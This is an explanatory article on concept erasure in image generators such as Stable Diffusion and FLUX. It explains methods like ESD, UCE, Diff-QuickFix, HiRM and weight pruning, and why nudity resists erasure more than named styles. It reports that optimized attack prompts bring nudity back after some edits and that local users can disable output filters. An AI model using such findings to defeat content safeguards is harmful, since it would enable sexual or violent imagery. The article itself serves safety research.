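# Why nudity and violence are harder to erase from image generators than named styles and people

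## How an image generator follows a prompt, and what it means to erase a concept

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Its makers train it on captioned pictures from the web. Stable Diffusion, the openly released generator used in most erasure research, was trained on more than 2.32 billion of them. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) points out that Stable Diffusion's makers kept even the pictures that the dataset's own labels marked as potentially inappropriate. The model can therefore produce pornography and gore, as well as depict real people and imitate the styles of living artists.

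Concept erasure means changing a trained generator so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) lists the drawbacks of the alternatives. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered pictures took 150,000 GPU-hours, and the model still produced nudity. A filter that inspects finished pictures needs little computing, but anyone who has the code can switch it off.

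An artist's style or a famous face can usually be erased without much damage to anything else the generator can draw. Nudity, gore and violence tend to reappear after they are erased, or erasing them damages other concepts. Much of the difference has to do with how a prompt's words influence the picture.

### From prompt to picture

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes the three parts of Stable Diffusion: a text encoder, a denoising network and an image decoder. The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Versions 1.4 and 1.5, which most experiments use, use the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. In this encoder, each token's vector includes information from the tokens before it, so the vector for "Gogh"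 in "Van Gogh" also includes information from "Van".

The denoising network does the drawing. In these versions it is a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input stage by stage and then enlarges it again; Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, count 70 layers in it. It works on a compressed form of the picture, the latent, an approach that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, introduced to save computation. In training, random noise $\epsilon$ goes on top of the latent of a real picture, and the network learns to predict that noise by minimizing

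$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\big\|^2 .$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent, $t$ is the time step (a higher $t$ means more noise), $c$ stands for the caption's token vectors, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over pictures, noise samples and time steps.

To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise, predicts the noise in it, subtracts a little of that noise and repeats, commonly for about 50 steps. Early steps set the composition and later ones fill in detail. The decoder then turns the last latent into pixels.

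The words enter at each step through cross-attention, the operation by which positions in the image take in information from the prompt's vectors. Rombach and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right)V,$$

$$Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\qquad K=W_K\,\tau(y),\qquad V=W_V\,\tau(y).$$

The prompt is $y$, and $\tau(y)$ is the text encoder's output, one vector per token. $\varphi(z_t)$ is the U-Net's current representation of the image, one vector per position. The learned matrix $W_Q$ turns each position into a query, while $W_K$ and $W_V$ turn each token into a key and a value. $QK^T$ scores every position against every token, and dividing by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a query vector, keeps the scores in a moderate range. The softmax converts each position's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the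 position then receives the sum of the tokens' values, multiplied by those weights. If a patch of sky matches the token "Gogh" strongly, it receives mostly the value that $W_V$ computes from "Gogh". Of the three matrices, only $W_K$ and $W_V$ act on the text, so they are a natural target for edits meant to stop a name from working.

Much of the U-Net does not receive the prompt directly. Its self-attention layers exchange information between image positions, and its residual blocks process existing image features. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars, only one of which was generated from a prompt containing the word "car". They found that the contribution of cross-attention depended on the word, while self-attention helped form the car in both pictures.

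One more formula governs how closely the picture follows the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, drop the caption at random during training, so that a single network learns to predict noise with a prompt and without one. At generation time the sampler runs both predictions and combines them. In the notation common in erasure papers,

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+\alpha\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\big].$$

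The first term is the prediction without a prompt. The bracket is what the prompt adds, and the guidance scale $\alpha$ multiplies it. With $\alpha=0$ the prompt has no effect, and with $\alpha=1$ the formula returns the ordinary prompted prediction. A larger value exaggerates the prompt's influence but makes the images somewhat less varied. A typical value of $\alpha$ is 7.5. (Ho and Salimans write $1+w$ for $\alpha$.)

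Newer generators differ in ways that matter for erasure. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer and learn to predict a velocity, the direction in which the latent should move, instead of the noise. Infinity builds the picture scale by scale instead of denoising. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, found a narrow layer between the text encoder and the image network in Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and Infinity. They erase concepts there by swapping in a replacement layer whose features they can switch off one at a time, and they evaluate this mainly on styles and objects. There is still little work on such models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, list 22 earlier methods, of which 19 have a test or adapted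 code for Stable Diffusion 1, five for FLUX and one for Stable Diffusion 3.

### Ways to erase a concept

Fine-tuning briefly trains a finished model further with a new objective. The standard example is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), by Gandikota and colleagues. It starts from the condition that the more an image $x$ looks like the concept $c$, the less likely the edited model should be to generate it.

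$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The original weights are $\theta^*$, the edited ones $\theta$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Bayes' rule turns this condition into one about noise predictions. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), a paper on erasure in newer generators, writes out the resulting loss, here with $z_t$ for the noisy latent:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{ESD}}=\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\Big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\big]\Big)\Big\|^2 .$$

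The expression in the large parentheses is the guidance formula with $-\eta$ in place of $\alpha$. ESD takes the change that the word "nudity" makes to the predicted noise, reverses it, and trains the network to predict the reversed result whenever the word appears. It needs no training images, because the copy being trained generates a partly denoised latent from the concept's name. A frozen copy of the original model then predicts the noise in that latent twice, once with the name and once without. The formula combines these two predictions into a target, and a gradient step moves the trained copy toward it. The edit takes a thousand such steps.

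The ESD-x variant trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains only the other layers. When Gandikota and colleagues erased "Van Gogh" with ESD-x, images generated from prompts with his name lost his style, and other artists' styles barely changed. ESD-u also removed traces of Van Gogh from images in many other artists' styles. They wanted this wider effect for nudity, because nudity can appear even when the prompt does not mention it.

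Closed-form edits compute new weights in one calculation instead of through gradual training. The usual reference, *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), rewrites the cross-attention matrices so that the words for the target concept produce the same outputs as the words for a harmless anchor concept (such as "clothed" for "naked"), while a list of other concepts keeps its old outputs. *Empty SPACE* (2026) repeats this kind of update until the matrix is sparse, meaning that many of its entries are zero. Such edits are fast, but Kumar and colleagues describe a familiar tradeoff in which weak edits leave traces of the concept and strong ones spoil the images.

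Pruning removes weights outright. According to Li and colleagues, ConceptPrune scores individual weights in the network's feed-forward layers, which process each image position on its own. It compares the weights' contributions with and without the concept in the prompt, then deletes those selected by this comparison.

Some methods intervene during generation and leave the model's weights unchanged, so they count as erasure only in a loose sense, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can skip them. Safe Latent Diffusion, by Schramowski and colleagues, adds a third noise prediction at each step, conditioned on a list of unwanted concepts such as violence, nudity and blood, and steers the image away from it. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the strongest setting cut the share of images that classifiers flagged as inappropriate from 39 to 9 percent, which is about the classifiers' false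 alarm rate.

### What "local" means

Erasure papers use "local" and "localized" for three properties that need not occur together. Basu and colleagues localize within the network, looking for the few layers that carry a style or an object and editing only those. GLoCE, another method that Li and colleagues describe, is local within the image, changing only the region where the concept appears. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) defines locality as the ability to keep drawing everything unrelated to the target, so that the erasure affects few other concepts.

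*Receler* also shows how easily the meanings are confused. The method inserts a small adapter after every cross-attention layer, equal in size to 0.37 percent of the U-Net. To protect other concepts, Huang and colleagues use the attention scores to locate the target in the image and penalize the adapter for any output outside that area. They are using a mask over the image to enforce a property of concepts. An intact background is weak evidence that a related concept would survive in the same spot, though they do test other object classes separately.

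The number of components an edit changes also doesn't determine how much it affects other images. ESD-x alters cross-attention throughout the U-Net but barely affects other artists' styles, while damage to a single layer that every image depends on could ruin them all. Unless the text says otherwise, localized erasure here means changing only a few components of the network, chosen because they carry the concept. A component can be a layer, a block, an attention head or a single neuron.

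### How researchers measure erasure

I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts) is a set of 4,703 prompts that Schramowski and colleagues took from Lexica, an archive of what real users typed into Stable Diffusion. The prompts cover seven categories, including sexual content, violence and self-harm, but automatic scoring rated only 1.5 percent of them as toxic. Many are implicit, meaning that they lead to unwanted content without naming it.

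Researchers usually check whether nudity has been erased with NudeNet, an image classifier that marks exposed body parts. Counts from different papers are not always comparable, because Schramowski and colleagues count only exposed genitalia, while Gandikota and colleagues also count other body parts.

Researchers use two other metrics to check whether erasing a concept has damaged the rest of the model. The CLIP score uses the CLIP model to measure how well a picture matches its prompt. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the statistics of a large batch of generated pictures with those of real photographs, and lower is better. Both metrics can miss such damage. On everyday captions, ESD-u at $\eta=1$ had a slightly better FID than the unedited model (13.68 against 14.50) and almost the same CLIP score, but a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ten ordinary object classes fell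 by 7 percent.

In ESD's own tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, erasure worked better for artists' styles than for nudity. Thirteen people rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how confident they were that a picture came from a given artist. Imitations from the unedited model averaged 3.21, and those made after ESD-x averaged 1.12. For nudity, ESD-u reduced the number of I2P images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134, so about one in six remained. A stronger setting, $\eta=10$, removed 92 percent of the nudity but reduced accuracy on ordinary objects by 34 percent. The two tests used different measures, a panel's ratings and a detector's counts, and they were not equally hard. The style prompts contained the artist's name, whereas many of the I2P prompts contain no word for nudity. That difference is a clue to why the same edit works better for "Van Gogh" than for nudity or violence.

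## How a name leads to a few components

In the prompt "a house in the style of Van Gogh", only the painter's name refers to his style. Researchers can therefore scramble only the name's vectors and look for the layers where restoring the original values brings the style back. Basu and colleagues did this in 2023 with causal tracing, a method earlier researchers had used to find where language models store facts.

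### Tracing a name through the network

Causal tracing compares three runs of the generator on the same caption.

1. In the clean run, the model generates an image as usual, and the researchers keep the output of every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the word vectors of the subject, here "Van Gogh". The image no longer matches the caption.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but give one layer the output it had in the clean run. In the U-Net, they do this at every denoising step.

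If the style returns, that one layer's output was enough to bring it back. The researchers repeat the third run for every other layer, and they score each layer by how much its restoration changes the match between the image $x$ and the caption $y$:

$$\text{effect}=\big|\,\mathrm{CLIPScore}(x_{\text{restored}},y)-\mathrm{CLIPScore}(x_{\text{corrupted}},y)\,\big|.$$

A layer counts as causal if the restored image matches the caption well enough. Basu and colleagues set the threshold by asking people whether restored images matched their captions, using ten prompts for each kind of content. They then ran the test on four kinds of content, none of which covers nudity or violence: 560 captions about style (80 objects, each in seven styles such as Monet's or Picasso's), 168 about objects in various places, 560 about colors, and a set about animals performing actions.

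The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The only site in the encoder that passed the test was the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject, which is "Gogh" for "Van Gogh". *TIE* (2026) notes that a token in this encoder cannot receive information from later ones. "Gogh" is therefore the first position where the two halves of the name can be combined, and the first self-attention layer is the earliest layer that can combine them.

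The same site mattered for style, objects, colors and actions, so information about the subject of any prompt seems to pass through it, and it can't be a store of Van Gogh's style in particular. An edit there can remove Van Gogh and spare Monet only if it changes the vector for Van Gogh's name but not the one for Monet's.

In the U-Net, by contrast, layers in many parts of the network could restore the content, with more of them in the half that enlarges the image than in the half that shrinks it. Which layers worked depended on the kind of content. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, actions or colors, and a cross-attention layer in the middle of the network restored only actions. Much of the information was in self-attention layers and residual blocks, which never receive the prompt directly.

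Basu and colleagues also added noise to the vectors of the entire prompt. They could still recover something close to the original image by restoring certain layers. So once the U-Net's features contain the content, the later layers don't need an intact prompt.

Causal tracing in the text encoder supports a version of the common claim that names are stored in a few components, since a name has a narrow route into the model. The support is much weaker for the denoising network. If several layers can each restore a style, editing one of them leaves the others able to produce it.

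### Swapping the prompt in a few layers

A year later, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, repeated the tracing on newer generators and found that the earlier results did not carry over well. Stable Diffusion 2.1 still had the single site in its text encoder, but SD-XL and DeepFloyd did not. SD-XL combines two CLIP-style encoders, while DeepFloyd uses T5, an encoder whose tokens take in information from the whole prompt. In the U-Net, only about 5 percent of SD-XL's layers were causal, and DeepFloyd had no strongly causal layer.

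Their replacement, LocoGen, changes which prompt a layer receives and leaves the vectors intact. Normally every cross-attention layer gets the same text vectors. LocoGen gives most layers the vectors for "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and gives a few neighboring layers the vectors for "a house in the style of a painting". If the image loses Van Gogh's style, those few layers control it. With $M$ cross-attention layers and a window of $m$ neighbors, there are $M-m+1$ windows to try. For styles and objects, LocoGen picks the window whose swap makes the image match the original caption least, and it uses the smallest $m$ that works.

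In Stable Diffusion 1.5, style depended on just two layers, starting at layer 8. Objects and "facts" (such as who the British monarch is, and therefore whose face appears) also depended on two, starting at layer 6. In SD-XL, which has 70 cross-attention layers, three layers starting at layer 45 controlled both style and facts, while objects needed five, starting at layer 15. Five people compared 132 pairs of images from before and after a swap and confirmed the expected change in 92.6 percent of cases.

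The first paper found style spread across the U-Net and the second found it in two layers, but their methods measure different things. Causal tracing finds layers whose features are enough to bring a style back. LocoGen searches only the cross-attention layers and finds those that must receive the name for the style to appear. A style can enter through two layers and then spread to many others, which would produce both results.

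Basu and colleagues also narrowed the search to single neurons. In the layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that LocoGen had picked out, they compared each neuron's activity on prompts with and without an artist's name and switched off the neurons whose activity differed most. Switching off 50 or 100 of 1,280 neurons removed the style. Switching off more neurons removed more of the style but also lowered image quality, probably because the same neurons carry other visual information.

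DeepFloyd was again the exception, because the layers that mattered depended on the prompt. They started at layer 6 for "the British monarch" and at layer 12 for "the President of the United States". So even for names, knowing which layers matter in one model may be of little use for another.

### Giving a name a new meaning

Once researchers know where a name enters, they can change what the model does with it. At these points, the network multiplies a token's vector by a matrix, such as $W_K$ or $W_V$ in cross-attention. Let $W_0$ be the original matrix, $c_i$ the vector of a target such as "Van Gogh", and $a_i$ the vector of its anchor, such as "painting". The edited matrix $W$ should turn $c_i$ into what $W_0$ makes of $a_i$. For each concept $c_j$ on a list of things to keep, it should give the same output as before. Written as a least-squares problem, this is

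$$\min_W\ \sum_{i\in E}\|Wc_i-W_0a_i\|^2+\sum_{j\in P}\|Wc_j-W_0c_j\|^2+\lambda\|W-W_0\|^2,$$

where $E$ is the list to erase and $P$ the list to preserve. The last term discourages changes of any kind, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Diff-QuickFix, the editing method that Basu and colleagues built on their tracing results, uses the first and third terms. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (UCE) uses the first and second.

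Every term is quadratic in $W$, so the minimum lies where the derivative is zero. With $W=W_0+\Delta$, that condition reads

$$\sum_{i\in E}\big(\Delta c_i+W_0c_i-W_0a_i\big)c_i^{T}+\Delta\sum_{j\in P}c_jc_j^{T}+\lambda\Delta=0 .$$

Collecting the terms that contain $\Delta$ on one side gives the edit:

$$\Delta=\Big[\sum_{i\in E}W_0(a_i-c_i)\,c_i^{T}\Big]M^{-1},\qquad M=\sum_{i\in E}c_ic_i^{T}+\sum_{j\in P}c_jc_j^{T}+\lambda I .$$

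*Empty SPACE* points out that the $\lambda$ term also guarantees that $M$ has an inverse. UCE computes the edit in less than a minute, and Diff-QuickFix does so in less than a second.

The simplest case, one name and an empty preserve list, shows what the edit does to everything else. For any vector $x$, the new output is

$$Wx=W_0x+\frac{c^{T}x}{\|c\|^2+\lambda}\;W_0(a-c).$$

If $x$ is the name itself and $\lambda$ is small, the result is almost exactly the anchor's output. If $x$ is perpendicular to the name's vector, nothing changes. In between, the change is proportional to the overlap, so a vector of the same length as $c$, with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to it, changes about a tenth as much. The preserve list is there to limit the effect of such overlaps. UCE's example is an edit that makes the model's doctors female and may also affect its teachers. Putting "teacher" on the preserve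 list makes $M$ larger in that direction, which reduces the unwanted change.

This kind of edit suits names well. Nearly every request for Van Gogh's style contains the token "Gogh", and therefore a vector that overlaps strongly with $c$, while requests for other things seldom do. The edit can therefore affect almost all the prompts it is meant for and few others, even though it doesn't change the U-Net's ability to paint in swirls. A prompt that leads to nudity without naming it may contain no vector close to $c$, in which case the edit has little effect.

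Diff-QuickFix applies the formula at the site that causal tracing found. It changes only the output matrix of the text encoder's first self-attention layer, the matrix that acts right after the attention operation. Basu and colleagues tried the same edit on each of the other 11 self-attention layers, but it never worked. They could also update a fact. After they redirected "the President of the United States" from Donald Trump to Joe Biden, the images' CLIP score fell from 0.28 to 0.23 with a caption naming Trump and rose from 0.22 to 0.29 with one naming Biden. A single edit could cover ten styles and objects.

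UCE applies the formula to $W_K$ and $W_V$ throughout the U-Net. It uses "art" as the anchor for an artist's name and the empty prompt as the anchor for "nudity", which the paper calls "moderating" the concept instead of erasing it. In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, erasing ten object classes one at a time reduced a classifier's average accuracy on the erased class from 78.2 to 2.6 percent, without reducing its accuracy on the other classes. Moderating "nudity" reduced the number of images with nudity generated from I2P prompts by only 49 percent.

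The number of names that can be erased is also limited. UCE could erase 100 artists with little loss of image quality, but at 500 the FID rose from 14.5 to 72.4. The formula suggests that this happens because, with hundreds of names in $E$, few vectors remain that overlap with none of them.

Basu and colleagues' LocoEdit applies the same kind of edit to $W_K$ and $W_V$, but only in the layers that LocoGen selects. It removed styles most clearly from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a fine-tuned relative, OpenJourney, and less clearly from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SD-XL. It did not work well on DeepFloyd, which uses a T5 text encoder instead of CLIP. In CLIP, the last token of a name contains most of what the edit needs to change. In T5, tokens after the name also contain information about it, and LocoEdit does not target them.

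### The same edit on styles, objects and nudity

Basu's group studied an earlier generation of models in both papers, but current work still builds on the site they found in the text encoder. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) first tested Diff-QuickFix on nudity. On a subset of I2P, the edit reduced the share of images with nudity from 24.8 to 7.1 percent. But it also lowered the CLIP score on everyday captions from 0.310 to 0.273, which suggests that it damaged images unrelated to nudity.

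They then tried a stronger edit in the same place, training the first block to move its output for nudity words toward random vectors. Nudity fell to 0.75 percent, but the CLIP score dropped to 0.187. Their explanation is that the early layers hold a loose collection of partial features that many concepts share, which the encoder combines into a coherent meaning only in later layers.

Their own method, HiRM, separates the place where the weights change from the place where it measures the effect. It trains only the first block of the text encoder, but the loss applies to the output of the last:

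$$\mathcal L=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|h_t-s\,r_t\big\|^2 .$$

Here $h_t$ is the last block's output for token $t$ of a prompt that names the target, $T$ is the number of tokens, $r_t$ is the vector that should replace $h_t$, and $s$ is a scaling factor. The vector $r_t$ is a random direction in the variant HiRM-R and comes from an anchor in HiRM-S. With random directions and the loss at the last block, nudity on the same subset of I2P fell to 2.5 percent and the CLIP score stayed at 0.301. Both versions of the edit changed the first block, so the result depended on the target of the edit as well as the component edited.

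To erase a style, Lee and colleagues trained on a single prompt such as "Van Gogh", but to erase nudity they used a list of nine terms, including "naked", "topless" and "exposed". They also needed a different anchor for nudity in HiRM-S, because no single word is an obvious harmless counterpart to it. They made one by subtracting the difference between prompts such as "naked woman in the apartment" and "woman in the apartment" from the representation of a nudity prompt.

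The table gives Lee and colleagues' results, in percent except for the CLIP score. The style and object figures come from UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark that uses a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and prompts that name both the object and the style. The nudity figures come from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The attack column shows how often prompts optimized against each edited model brought nudity back.

| Model | Style erased | Other styles kept | Object erased | Other objects kept | I2P images with nudity | Successful attacks | CLIP score, everyday captions |
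|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | – | – | – | 17.8 | 78.2 | 0.315 |
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 3.8 | 74.7 | 0.313 |
| UCE | 98.4 | 60.2 | 94.3 | 39.4 | 0.9 | 35.2 | 0.306 |
| Diff-QuickFix | 96.4 | 93.9 | 94.0 | 98.4 | 2.0 | 53.5 | 0.289 |
| HiRM-R | 95.5 | 89.3 | 93.2 | 98.2 | 1.0 | 22.5 | 0.304 |
| HiRM-S | 96.2 | 92.7 | 96.2 | 97.8 | 0.7 | 19.0 | 0.306 |

Diff-QuickFix shows the contrast most clearly. It handles styles and objects about as well as HiRM, but on nudity it has the lowest CLIP score in the table, and more than half of the attacks succeed. Lee and colleagues suggest that nudity is harder because it is more abstract and often comes from a combination of cues, such as posture and the amount of bare skin. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it directly.

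HiRM's results are evidence against a simple version of the claim that localized erasure fails on nudity. HiRM changes one block of the text encoder, and nudity on I2P falls from 17.8 percent to 1 percent or less, even though many I2P prompts contain no explicit word. Part of this drop may come from the list of nine terms that Lee and colleagues gave every method they tested. With that list, UCE left nudity in 0.9 percent of images, although it had cut nudity by only 49 percent in its own paper. The two papers may also have counted nudity differently.

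However, the test for damage was easier for nudity than for styles. For styles and objects, the benchmark checks whether the model can still draw concepts close to the target. For nudity, the table has only a general score on everyday captions, which could stay high even if the model had become worse at drawing swimmers or classical statues. The choice of benchmark also affects the results in the other columns. UCE kept other objects intact in its own tests but keeps only 39 percent of them here.

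### What happens on newer models

Some diffusion transformers, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, don't have the separate cross-attention layers that LocoGen searches. To run LocoEdit on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, Kumar and colleagues had to replace its search step, and the adapted version had almost no effect on styles. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, their classifier recognized the requested style in 62 percent of images before the edit and 59 percent after. On FLUX, recognition went from 32 to 34 percent. The method did work on Infinity-8B, where recognition fell from 63 to 20 percent. When they removed up to ten styles one after another, LocoEdit and UCE both got sharply worse, because the errors from each edit added up.

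On FLUX, nudity was easier to reduce than style in these tests. The count of inappropriate images on I2P fell from 605 to 335 with LocoEdit and to 173 with UCE, while neither method made styles any less recognizable. This is only weak evidence that nudity is really easier to erase than style on FLUX, because the classifier recognized so few styles in FLUX's images even before erasure. Lee and colleagues also found a smaller effect for UCE, which reduced the share of I2P images with nudity on FLUX only from 4.5 to 3.3 percent.

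HiRM transfers only partly to FLUX. FLUX also uses a CLIP encoder, so Lee and colleagues could insert their edited encoder without further training. Nudity on I2P fell from 4.5 to 3.2 percent, and the CLIP score on everyday captions did not change. Diff-QuickFix, transferred in the same way, left nudity at 4.4 percent. Concept Ablation, which fine-tunes FLUX's denoising network, reduced it to 1.8 percent alone and 1.1 percent combined with HiRM. One likely reason for HiRM's weaker effect is that FLUX also processes the prompt with T5, so a concept erased from the CLIP encoder can still reach the denoising network.

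## Whether nudity and violence sit in particular components

If nudity had its own components in the denoising network, editing them might prevent it regardless of how it was requested. Basu's group ran localization experiments on styles, objects and facts, but not on nudity, so their results don't settle the question. Later researchers looked for nudity directly, and one study measured it the same way as styles and famous people.

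### One measurement for six kinds of content

In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025), Zarei, Basu and colleagues wrote prompts about 1,108 artists' styles, 30 celebrities, 31 copyrighted characters, 20 landmarks, 40 animals and 50 safety-related subjects, such as "a naked woman" and "a dead body covered in blood". Each prompt has a neutral version that replaces the subject with a general term, so "the Batman walking through a desert" becomes "a character walking through a desert".

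They ran the prompts on three diffusion transformers. PixArt-α has 28 blocks and takes in the prompt through cross-attention, as Stable Diffusion 1.5 does, but with a T5 text encoder. SANA has 10 blocks and uses a small language model as its text encoder. FLUX has 57 blocks and processes the prompt in a separate branch, which exchanges information with the image branch through shared attention.

To find the blocks that matter for a subject, Zarei and colleagues compute the attention contribution of its words. For image position $i$ and token $j$ in a given block, this is

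$$\mathrm{cont}_{i,j}=\Big\|\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{attn}^{h}_{i,j}\;v^{h}_{j}\,W^{h}_{o}\Big\|_2 .$$

The sum runs over the block's $H$ attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention operation. $\mathrm{attn}^{h}_{i,j}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to token $j$ in head $h$, $v^{h}_{j}$ is the token's value vector, and $W^{h}_{o}$ is the head's output matrix. The score is the length of the vector that the token adds to the image at that position. The attention weight alone could be misleading, because a token with a large weight and a tiny value vector adds almost nothing. Zarei and colleagues average the score over image positions, prompts and random seeds, combine it across the tokens that name the subject, and rank the blocks by the result.

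A block's high score doesn't prove that the image depends on it, so they test this by swapping prompts. They generate the image again with the original prompt, but give the $K$ highest-ranked blocks the neutral prompt. On FLUX, where the prompt's representation changes from block to block, they run the model once with each prompt and copy the neutral run's text vectors into the chosen blocks. If Batman disappears, those blocks were needed to add him to the image. They use LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, to check whether the subject is still there, and a separate measure of stylistic similarity to check whether a style is.

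LocoGen uses the same kind of swap but has to try every window of neighboring layers. The ranking is about 28 times faster than LocoGen on PixArt-α and nearly as good. With six blocks, LocoGen's best window lowered the similarity to the artist's style from 0.848 to 0.767, and the ranked blocks lowered it to 0.778.

On PixArt-α, four blocks were enough to remove the style of about 80 percent of the artists. Removing Picasso's style took six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's took about 12, or more than 40 percent of the network. Van Gogh is the standard example of a style that is easy to erase. If that holds for PixArt-α as well as for Stable Diffusion, the number of blocks that use a name is a poor predictor of how hard the concept is to remove. Flat, abstract styles such as Patrick Caulfield's tended to need fewer blocks than detailed, textured ones. This pattern is only suggestive, because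 it came from asking GPT-4o what the artists in each group had in common.

The results also varied with the model and the kind of content. Most subjects were concentrated in a few blocks in SANA but spread more widely in PixArt-α. On FLUX, the swap removed characters, landmarks and celebrities much more readily than animals. Most of the animal prompts use common nouns such as "penguin" or "giraffe", so this fits the idea that proper names influence the image through unusually few blocks.

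The results for the safety category are much less informative. Zarei and colleagues plot them without giving numbers and show nudity and violence together, so a reader can't tell whether one is more concentrated than the other. They also don't mention the safety category when they describe which subjects are most concentrated in FLUX.

Even with better reporting, the test would also be limited by its reliance on words that name the subject. The score adds up the contributions of those words' tokens, and every safety prompt has such tokens, as in "a topless woman". The test therefore locates the blocks where the word "topless" takes effect. An implicit prompt has no such token to score and no obvious neutral version to substitute. The blocks that produce nudity when the prompt doesn't ask for it may or may not be the same ones.

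Zarei and colleagues then erased concepts by fine-tuning only five of PixArt-α's 28 blocks. For the 30 artists whose styles the model reproduced best, this worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. It also did less damage to other styles and used about 30 percent less memory. They designed this experiment for styles and copyrighted characters, not nudity.

### Deleting the weights behind nudity

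The best evidence that nudity can be localized comes from methods that select individual weights and delete them. An early one is ConceptPrune, from Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, which works on the 16 feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5's U-Net. Such a layer turns its input $z$ into hidden activations $h$ and then into an output:

$$h=\sigma(W_1z),\qquad z'=W_2h .$$

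Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and ConceptPrune deletes entries only from $W_2$. It runs the model on two sets of prompts, such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and "a cat", and scores every entry of $W_2$ on each set:

$$S_{ij}=|W_{2,ij}|\;\|H_j\|_2 .$$

$H_j$ collects the activations of hidden unit $j$ over all prompts in the set and all image positions. A weight scores highly if it is large and the unit that feeds it is active. The formula comes from Wanda, a method for shrinking language models by deleting the weights with the lowest scores. ConceptPrune deletes high-scoring weights instead. A weight must satisfy two conditions at some denoising step:

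1. Its score on the target prompts is among the top $k$ percent in its row of $W_2$.
2. Its score on the target prompts is higher than its score on the reference prompts.

The first condition also picks up weights that help draw the cat, and the second is meant to spare them. Chavhan and colleagues combine the selections from the early denoising steps, usually the first 10 of 50, and set the selected weights to zero. These are less than 3 percent of the weights in these matrices, or about 0.12 percent of the model. After the deletion, the number of I2P prompts that produced nudity fell from 796 to 47.

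Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, ask more directly what would happen if a given weight were zero. Their method, CAD, starts from a quantity $J$ that measures how much the word "naked" changes the predicted noise:

$$J(w)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_w(z_t,\varnothing,t)-\epsilon_w(z_t,c,t)\big\|^2 ,$$

where $w$ stands for the weights, $c$ for the prompt "naked" and $\varnothing$ for the empty prompt. (CAD treats the prediction for the empty prompt as fixed when it takes derivatives.) Setting weight $w_i$ to zero changes it by $-w_i$, so a first-order Taylor expansion gives

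$$J(w)-J(w\text{ with }w_i=0)\;\approx\;w_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}.$$

The right-hand side is the weight's attribution score. If the score is positive, deleting the weight should make the prompt "naked" behave more like no prompt. One forward and one backward pass give the scores of all weights, whereas an earlier method for image classifiers needed 100,000 trial runs to explain a single prediction. The approximation ignores interactions between weights, so Nguyen and colleagues checked it by deleting random sets of weights from Stable Diffusion 1.4 a thousand times. The predicted changes in $J$ correlated well with the real ones.

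They then deleted the 0.075 percent of weights with the highest scores for "naked". On I2P, NudeNet's detections of exposed body parts fell from 798 to 43, compared with 62 for ConceptPrune and 88 for ESD. The CLIP score on everyday captions barely changed, from 31.32 to 31.30. Detections of female breasts fell from 271 to 6, but detections of male genitalia fell only from 18 to 13, so the weights that matter most for the word "naked" may mainly be used to generate female nudity.

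How much nudity the model produces depends on weights that suppress it as well as weights that promote it. When Nguyen and colleagues deleted the 0.1 percent of weights with the most negative scores for "naked", calculated with a slightly different $J$, detections rose from 798 to 991.

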